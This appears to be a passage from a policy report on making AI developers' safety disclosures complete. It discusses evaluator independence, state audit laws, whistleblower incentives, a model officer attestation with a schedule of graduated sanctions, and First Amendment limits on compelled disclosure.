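The plan estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. It describes these estimates as very uncertain. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company in California's large-developer category about 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue, so money is a smaller obstacle than access and time.

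Recent practice has fallen short even of AAL-1. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work to fit the shorter time.

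OpenAI gave deeper access after the Hugging Face attack. It let METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But the attack was already public, so the investigators knew what to ask for. Someone searching for omissions does not know which records matter, so they need access to the full list of them.

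### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Outside evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies they assess, and those companies decide whether to invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", the news organisation CalMatters reported. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed in writing that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

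Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, and she asked what they were avoiding saying. Nobody in these accounts identifies a finding that an evaluator softened, so the accounts show that the pressure exists but not how much it changes what evaluators report. The concern is especially serious for omissions, because an evaluator can please a client by not asking for another set of logs.

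Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access similar to its employees'. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic, whose AI tools it promotes to other companies.

The existing laws and current proposals deal with these pressures in different ways.

| Scheme | Must developers use a verifier? | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Main safeguard |
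|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, every year | The developer | The developer, as the auditor's client | Auditors need expertise and must have no financial conflicts |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | Usually the developer | State standards and a public registry |
| California proposal, November 2026 | Yes | Possibly state officials | The developer | Licences that the state can revoke |
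| ARI plan, first phase | Yes | The government does the work itself | The government | No private verifier to influence |
| ARI plan, final phase | Yes | The developer picks one and the government another for each area of risk | Developers, through a fund run by the regulator | Limits on income from one developer; compulsory rotation |

Illinois requires an independent auditor but lets the developer hire one, so the auditor's next contract may depend on the developer's goodwill. According to National Law Review, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report, and send them to the state within 30 days of receiving it. If state officials see only the redacted version, they cannot judge whether the developer blacked out the most important gap.

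California's two new laws set standards for verifiers. SB 813 creates what Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with rules on independence. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* confirms that neither law requires companies to use these verifiers or auditors, so a developer with something to hide can decline to be checked.

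Newsom's November proposal would close that gap. Developers would have to undergo continuing assessment by licensed verifiers, who would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would also consider assigning verifiers itself. These recommendations need legislation. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days.

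Under ARI's plan, government examiners would do all the work at first because ARI believes no healthy market in verification exists yet. Private verifiers would join only in areas of risk where officials certified that enough capacity existed. In the last phase, two verifiers would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. This comparison is well suited to finding omissions. If the government's verifier lists ten tests and the developer's lists seven, the regulator learns which tests were missing and which verifier overlooked them.

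The best evidence for having the state assign auditors comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment conducted with Gujarat's regulator. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had independent teams repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

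The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show what assigning auditors would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Those auditors were also checking readings from chimneys that anyone could measure again. An AI regulator could likewise repeat a published test, but it would need access to the developer's records to catch an auditor who had overlooked an omission.

A state that assigned verifiers at random would still draw them from a small group, at least at first. NPR reports an estimate that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and many people with the right skills have worked with AI companies or know people who do. METR uses a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff.

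### Staff who know what is missing

Employees can fill gaps in the records, and they may be the only people who can explain why a test never took place. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected breaches of the law. Neither law protects the contractor who ran the pathogen test. The November proposal would extend SB 53's protections to contractors and former employees.

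SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities and to managers or colleagues who can investigate. It does not mention outside evaluators, although they may be best able to recognise that a result is missing.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why that gap matters. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni says he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

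OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers say their dismissal has had a chilling effect on former colleagues. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who is unsure what the rules allow may tell an evaluator less.

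Rewards might offset some of that risk. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, more than either auditors or the SEC. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases, against 14 per cent elsewhere. Among employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had left under pressure or had been given significantly different responsibilities.

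Healthcare may differ from other industries in ways besides the rewards, and it supplied only a small share of the cases. But *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) also found, in a laboratory experiment, that payments made participants significantly more likely to report wrongdoing, without much weakening their other reasons for doing so. The evidence that rewards increase reporting is therefore reasonably good, although none of it comes from AI companies.

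If an AI law sets low fines, a share of them would be a small reward for a whistleblower. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. California's maximum for one violation of SB 53 is exactly $1 million, so a scheme copied from the SEC's would pay nothing for exposing one omission. Without the threshold, it would pay at most $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher would lose by being dismissed. A legislature could instead pay fixed rewards from a public fund, or base rewards on the importance of the missing information.

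### How much corporate fraud comes to light

Nobody has measured the share of AI developers' omissions that outsiders discover. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) provides the nearest benchmark, an estimate of how many frauds at large listed companies go undetected.

Economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after it had audited Enron, to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had a strong reason to search for problems they might otherwise inherit. Investors, journalists and regulators also examined these companies unusually closely. Frauds came to light at them about three times as often as at other companies. If both groups had been cheating equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then only about one fraud in three normally comes to light.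 From this the economists estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in an average year.

Both assumptions affect the estimate. The economists present evidence that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, but if those clients had cheated twice as often, the normal detection rate would be two in three. Even intense scrutiny probably misses some frauds. If it exposed only 70 per cent of those at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be about 23 per cent.

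If the chance of detection is one in three, a penalty deters only if it is more than three times the gain, so the $10 million omission would require a penalty above $30 million. The chance of detecting the omission of a single unwelcome test result is probably lower. The companies in the study already had outside auditors with a legal right to see their accounts, and false profits tend to be discovered eventually because the cash is missing. A hidden pathogen result leaves no missing cash and may stay hidden unless an employee discloses it or someone misuses the model.

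Incidents that affect outsiders are easier to find. Cruise's omission lasted less than three weeks, while some of DuPont's lasted more than 20 years. So a regulator should estimate the chance of detection separately for each kind of omission. If only the company has records, that estimate should be well below one in three unless auditors can inspect the logs.

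## How an attestation and its sanctions could be drafted

Two American safety regulators already require complete information, and an AI law could borrow their wording. Their rules differ on who is at fault when nobody noticed an omission.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) applies to companies that hold or seek a nuclear licence. The information they give the commission, and the records the law requires them to keep, must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". This duty falls on the company and is not limited to what it knows. If AI developers had the same duty, a transparency report that omitted the pathogen result would breach it even if the result had sat unread in a contractor's folder. A gap in the test records would also be a breach if the law required the developer to keep them.

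The FDA requires many makers of medical devices to file a premarket notification before selling a new product. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the submitter must state a belief, to the best of his or her knowledge, that the filing is truthful and accurate "and that no material fact has been omitted". The FDA provides a form for this signed statement, the *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement*, with a space for the signer's position in the company. Because the statement covers only what the signer believes, an officer who had never heard about the contractor's result could sign it truthfully.

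For some devices in class III, the highest-risk category, the signer must also certify having conducted "a reasonable search of all information known or otherwise available" about problems with that type of device (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). This requirement is closer to what an AI law needs, because an investigator can check whether a search took place without proving what anyone believed.

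Both rules have weaknesses. NRC licensees must also report information with significant implications for public safety within two working days, but a company breaches this duty only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so it can avoid the duty by never reaching that conclusion. The device statement leaves the signer to decide what is material. FDA's definitions for its stricter approval process, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, are tougher because they can treat silence as a false statement of material fact if it would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion about a device's safety, even if nobody meant to mislead. With a similar definition in an AI law, a regulator could avoid the argument that defeated the investors in *Macquarie*.

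An AI law could use the nuclear wording for the company and the device wording, including its search requirement, for the officer. The company would then be responsible for any material gap, while the officer would be responsible only for what she knew and how well she searched. This would also address the main objection to SB 1047's perjury clause, that an honest officer might go to jail.

### A model attestation

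An attestation for a transparency report could fit into six clauses:

1. This statement covers the transparency report for [model], every version of the model that the company tested, and all results that the company or its contractors held at noon on [date].
2. Annex A lists [number] evaluations. These are all the dangerous-capability evaluations of those versions that anyone planned, started or finished for the company, including failed, repeated and cancelled ones.
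3. Annex B lists everything the company withheld from the public report, with the legal ground for each redaction. The regulator has the full text.
4. I asked every team and contractor that I had reason to think might hold results, and staff from outside those teams compared Annex A with the test logs.
5. To the best of my knowledge after that inquiry, the report and annexes are accurate and omit no material fact, apart from the gaps listed in Annex C.
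6. If the company learns that this statement was wrong, or obtains a later result that materially changes it, it will tell the regulator within five working days and publish a correction within 15 days.

**Scope and cut-off date.** A cut-off at the moment of publication would leave no gap, but a test that finished overnight could make the statement false. A cut-off a week earlier would give staff time to check the list. A company could then schedule an unwelcome test for the day after the cut-off, but it would still have to list it in Annex A as a planned test and report a materially worse result under clause 6. Covering only the released version would miss results from versions without safeguards. Covering every model the company owns would be too much for one report and would suit an annual attestation better.

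**Index of evaluations.** The law could instead require a list of only the material results, or only the tests run under the developer's own framework, but either would give the head of safety more room to leave out the pathogen result. The signatory writes in the number of evaluations because the most successful oath in the experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues included the exact figure people were about to report. This is weak evidence, but writing in the number takes almost no effort.

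Officers worried about penalties may list so much that nobody can find the important results. The pathogen result, for example, could be one of 10,000 rows in Annex A. The law could let developers group automated repeats of one test into a single entry that gives the number of attempts and the range of results. It could also require them to list first any result that came close to or passed a danger threshold in their own framework.

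A more serious objection is that a developer may run fewer tests, as economic theory predicts. Listing cancelled tests reveals this only if someone wrote down the testing plan. The law should therefore also name a minimum set of tests, each with its own entry in Annex A, even if the entry is only "not run" and the reason. Reporting a bad result should never be a violation in itself.

The rules could let a developer redact methods and detailed results, but not the existence, date or subject of an evaluation. A ban on all redactions could force the developer to publish instructions for growing a pathogen, while unlimited redaction would let it hide the test altogether.

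**Inquiry and known gaps.** Having the signatory name the steps she took gives an honest officer a defence and an investigator something to check. She could instead vouch only for her belief, as device makers do, or guarantee completeness outright. Annex C also lets her declare known gaps, much as New York's cybersecurity rules provide for an acknowledgment of non-compliance. The law should require the company to set a date for filling each gap, so that it can't list every awkward result as one.

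The duty to correct errors could end with the next report, or last as long as anyone can use the model. The longer period is better, because researchers may discover a dangerous capability months after release. The law should also treat the company as knowing of an error once it has facts that would make a reasonable person suspect one. Otherwise the law would repeat the weakness in the NRC's notification rule.

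### Choosing the signatory

An older version of the FDA form required the signature of a responsible person at the firm and did not allow the consultant who had helped with the filing to sign. That prevents a company from hiring someone to take the blame, but the company could still have a junior employee sign.

The chief executive is unlikely to have read the test logs, but decides when to launch and how much to spend on testing, so nobody can easily overrule his or her signature. The head of safety knows the results and can judge whether a missing one matters, but the chief executive may be able to dismiss him or her. Directors can question both, but if the whole board signed, each director could claim to have relied on the others.

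Critics could fairly object that the officer with the least power would become the scapegoat. At HealthSouth, one of the finance chiefs went to prison, while the jury acquitted the chief executive, who had blamed his subordinates. Sub-certification under Sarbanes-Oxley can likewise protect top executives.

It would be best for two people to sign different statements. The head of safety would sign the six clauses. The chief executive would attest that the head of safety had the necessary staff and access. The chief executive would also attest to knowing of no missing material fact and, after asking, of nobody who had cancelled, narrowed or hidden a test to avoid its result. A board committee would receive both statements, and any refusal to sign, but would not sign anything itself.

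The head of safety would need further protection. She should be able to refuse to sign and send her reasons directly to the regulator. If the company dismisses or replaces a signatory, it should have to report this within five days. It should not be allowed to pay the head of safety's fines or tie her bonus to the launch date. Anyone who pressed her to sign a false statement should face the same penalty as a signatory who lied. A company could still hire a head of safety who was unlikely to refuse, but this would help the chief executive less if the chief executive also had to sign.

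Fear of prosecution might also discourage capable people from taking the job. To reduce that risk, the law should limit criminal charges to people who knew the statement was false, and treat a documented search as strong evidence of good faith.

### A sequence of sanctions

The table sets out one possible sequence, with amounts for a developer that has an annual turnover of $20 billion. The figures are illustrative.

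| Sanction | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Correction window | The company learns of a material omission, and its records show that it made a reasonable search before signing | 15 days to correct the report without a fine |
| Daily penalty | The company has not corrected the report 15 days after learning of the omission | 0.005% of turnover ($1 million) a day until it does |
| Turnover-based fine | A reasonable search would have prevented the omission, or someone in charge made it deliberately | Up to 0.1% ($20 million) if careless; up to 3% ($600 million) if deliberate |
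| Mandatory audit | A careless or deliberate omission | Two years of audits by a verifier the regulator chooses, at the company's expense |
| Personal penalty | A signatory failed to make the search she described, or knew that the statement was false | Loss of the launch bonus and a one-year ban on signing if careless; prosecution if she knew |
| Limits on deployment | The company defies a final order to correct the report, or deliberately hid a serious danger | No new releases until an independent verifier has checked the corrected report |

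The correction window has a precedent in California, where the climate regulator promised not to penalise incomplete emissions reports in the first year if companies made a good-faith effort to keep all the relevant data (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025). An AI regulator should set a similar condition, because a developer that has deleted its logs cannot show that it searched them.

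Oregon can fine drug companies up to $10,000 a day for failing to report under its drug price law, according to Philomath News, a local news site. At the maximum rate, an AI developer would owe only $3.65 million after a year, which is why the daily penalty in the table is a percentage of turnover. The penalty in the table also has no cap, unlike the daily fines that Honda faced.

The law must also define a violation. Each omitted evaluation or incident could count as one violation, however many documents it is missing from, and omitted runs of the same test could count together as one. A developer would have to correct an immaterial omission, but it would not be a violation. The daily penalty and the percentage caps would apply to each report as a whole, and the regulator would set the fine mainly by the most serious omission. Hiding one pathogen result could therefore bring a larger fine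 than leaving out 79 harmless entries. A violation would count as repeated if it happened within five years after the regulator notified the company of an earlier one, even if the two concerned different subjects. The caps would double for a repeated violation.

Percentage-based fines also reduce the burden on smaller developers. A company with a turnover of $500 million would owe $25,000 a day, and at most $500,000 for a careless omission or $15 million for a deliberate one. But a start-up with billions in investment and almost no revenue would pay next to nothing, so the law could base fines on the past year's spending on computing when that exceeds turnover. A developer below the revenue threshold could sign a shorter statement covering only the index. The law should also adjust the scope of a mandatory audit to the size of the company, since $4 million a year in audits is 0.8 per cent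 of a $500 million turnover.

A small regulator could manage parts of this sequence. A daily penalty grows without a new decision each day, and software could compare machine-readable indexes with the computing records that developers supply. But the regulator would still need investigators to prove a deliberate omission. New York City missed suspected breaches of its hiring law, and a better penalty schedule would not have helped the city find them. A fee on large developers could pay for more staff.

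### One missing result and three developers

Suppose three developers, each with a turnover of $20 billion, publish transparency reports that omit the contractor's pathogen result. As in the earlier examples, the omission is worth $10 million to each developer.

In one example, an honest developer's head of safety asks every team and contractor for results before she signs the attestation, but one contractor sends the wrong file. A month after the launch, the contractor notices the mistake and sends the right one. The developer tells the regulator within three days and publishes a correction within 12 days. It pays no fine and faces no audit because it kept a copy of her request.

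A dishonest developer could imitate this by launching first and then claiming to have just discovered the result. To make that harder, the law could require proof of the search that dates from before the signature, allow each developer only one correction without penalty every two years, and recover any measurable profit from the delay.

**The careless developer.** The head of safety leaves the inquiries to an assistant and never checks whether anyone contacted the contractors. Nine months later, the regulator finds an invoice for a test that Annex A does not list and notifies the company. The company publishes the result 25 days after the notice, ten days late, and owes $10 million in daily penalties. It also owes the maximum fine for carelessness, $20 million, and $8 million for two years of audits, for a total of $38 million. The head of safety loses her launch bonus and cannot sign another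 report for a year.

This company did not know about the result, so it never weighed the penalty against the $10 million. It saved only the cost of a proper search, perhaps $200,000. Suppose one launch in five has an overlooked result and the regulator finds one in ten of those results. Skipping the search then costs an average of $760,000 per launch, so the company would do better to search.

**The deliberate developer.** The chief executive and the head of safety both read the result and agreed to leave it out. An employee reports them a year after the launch. Because they knew about the omission when they signed, the 15 days began then. The company therefore owes 350 days of penalties, or $350 million. With the maximum fine and the audits, the total is $958 million. Both signatories face prosecution, and the company cannot release another model until a verifier has checked the corrected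 report.

If the regulator catches one such omission in ten and can prove intent in half of those cases, the company's expected loss is about $49 million, nearly five times what it gained. When the regulator catches an omission but cannot prove intent, the company pays $28 million for carelessness and the audits.

The result changes if hiding the test brought a major launch forward by a month and was worth $500 million. Suppose a one-month halt to new releases would cost the company another $500 million, bringing its total loss if caught to about $1.46 billion. Even if the regulator could always prove intent, the omission would pay unless the chance of detection was above 34 per cent. For gains this large, the law would have to rely on better detection and on the threat of personal penalties for the two signatories.

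To give the deliberate developer a reason to confess, the law could set a fixed charge of $30 million for developers that confess before any inquiry begins. That is more than the $10 million gain but less than the $49 million expected loss. The law could also grant immunity from prosecution to a signatory who comes forward, unless the omission was her idea.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. American courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that compel non-commercial speech. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and laws often fail this test. For commercial speech, such as facts about a product, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. An even more lenient test can apply to purely factual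 and uncontroversial information.

The case most often cited against transparency laws is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. California had required social media companies to report to the state twice a year on their content moderation. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the reports had to explain whether and how a company's terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Communications Daily's *9th Circuit Deals Setback to Calif. Social Media Transparency Law* (2024) reports that the judges thought this requirement probably compelled non-commercial speech and would fail strict scrutiny.

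The Ninth Circuit suggested that California could ask only whether a company moderated certain categories of speech, without making it define them, or could require a sample of removed posts. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, objected that these were not real alternatives, because the court acknowledged that they might be unconstitutional too. Still, they indicate that asking a company for facts is legally safer than asking for its views on a disputed subject.

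The same court drew that line more clearly on 9 November 2026, in a challenge by business groups to two California climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that it let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated these reports as commercial speech because they contained facts about a company's operations that mattered to investors. But it found that two other duties were probably unconstitutional:

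- Companies would have had to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties, which the court considered too remote from their own business.
- They would also have had to assess the financial risks that climate change posed to them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that this required predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

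On this reasoning, the index of evaluations would be the easiest part of the model attestation to defend, because it lists what the company did to its own model and what happened. A contractor's test should also qualify, since the company commissioned it and it concerns the company's product. A duty to report what customers do with the model would look more like the third-party emissions, and a duty to predict how AI will affect society would be the hardest to defend.

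Clause 5 is harder to classify, because whether a fact is material depends on a judgment about risk. A legislature could reduce the problem by tying materiality to the danger thresholds in the developer's own framework. But developers could then set high thresholds, so the law would also need a list of results that are always material, such as a model helping an untrained person complete a step in making a weapon.

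A state can sometimes require a company to explain itself. Oregon requires drug companies to report the costs, revenues and prices of certain drugs whose price has risen by 10 per cent or more in a year, and to explain the increase. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), two of the three judges upheld the whole reporting requirement as commercial speech, because it concerned particular products on the market. By analogy, a state could probably ask a developer why it released a particular model despite a bad test result, though this would be less legally secure than asking for the result itself. The third judge thought that some of Oregon's requirements, including the explanation, went too far, and PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, asked the US Supreme Court to review the case.

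The emissions ruling also shows what evidence a state will need. The court accepted studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent. It rejected California's separate claim that the law prevented misleading statements, because the state had not shown that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. So lawmakers who want an attestation should first collect documented cases of incomplete safety reports. They have no comparable study showing that attestations make AI safer.

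### The challenge to California's training-data law

The Ninth Circuit is now considering an AI disclosure law directly. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. The company claims that the law compels speech, takes its property and is unconstitutionally vague, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). The company appealed.

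The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments and cited the recent rulings on drug prices and climate. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

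The court's choice of legal test matters more for other AI laws than whether xAI wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI wants strict scrutiny, the lower court applied intermediate scrutiny, and California argues for a more lenient test. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. An attestation of test results would fit that description well. But even a victory for California on training data would not settle whether a state can require an officer to vouch personally for a safety report.

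### Public reports and confidential filings

A state could reduce the constitutional risk by requiring less public disclosure. The developer would publish its report, the signed statement and a redacted index, and file the full index confidentially with the regulator. A confidential filing should be easier to defend because it doesn't force a company to say anything to the public. It could still be vulnerable, since the social media companies in *X Corp.* also sent their reports to the state, though California planned to publish those. But customers and outside researchers couldn't check the full index for missing tests.

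Trade secrets raise a separate constitutional question, because publishing one may count as taking private property, for which the government must pay compensation. Oregon's drug law lets the state publish a trade secret when the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit rejected PhRMA's claim that any use of this power would be an unconstitutional taking. The judge who dissented on speech agreed on this point, because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long had a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection. An AI law should therefore state from the start when officials may publish what developers file. In xAI's case, the lower court found the trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Annex B would make such claims specific by requiring the developer to give a ground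 for each redaction.

Oregon's experience also suggests that companies will use a trade-secret exception heavily. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. PhRMA puts the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023, and the state had published none of the information. Many of the claims may be valid, but a regulator that has to challenge each claim individually will probably challenge only a few. An AI law could make redactions expire after two years unless the developer justified them again. It could also have officials check a random sample of redactions, and it could treat a knowingly false trade-secret claim as a deliberate omission.

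Finally, the law should be drafted so that the rest stays in force if a court strikes down one part. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) notes that California's emissions law expressly allows courts to remove an invalid provision and keep the rest. The lower court must still decide whether the duty to report a company's own emissions can stand without the duty to report those of third parties. In an AI law, the confidential index, the public report and the officer's statement should each have its own duty and its own penalty, so that if a court struck down the public report, the regulator would still have a signed list of tests.
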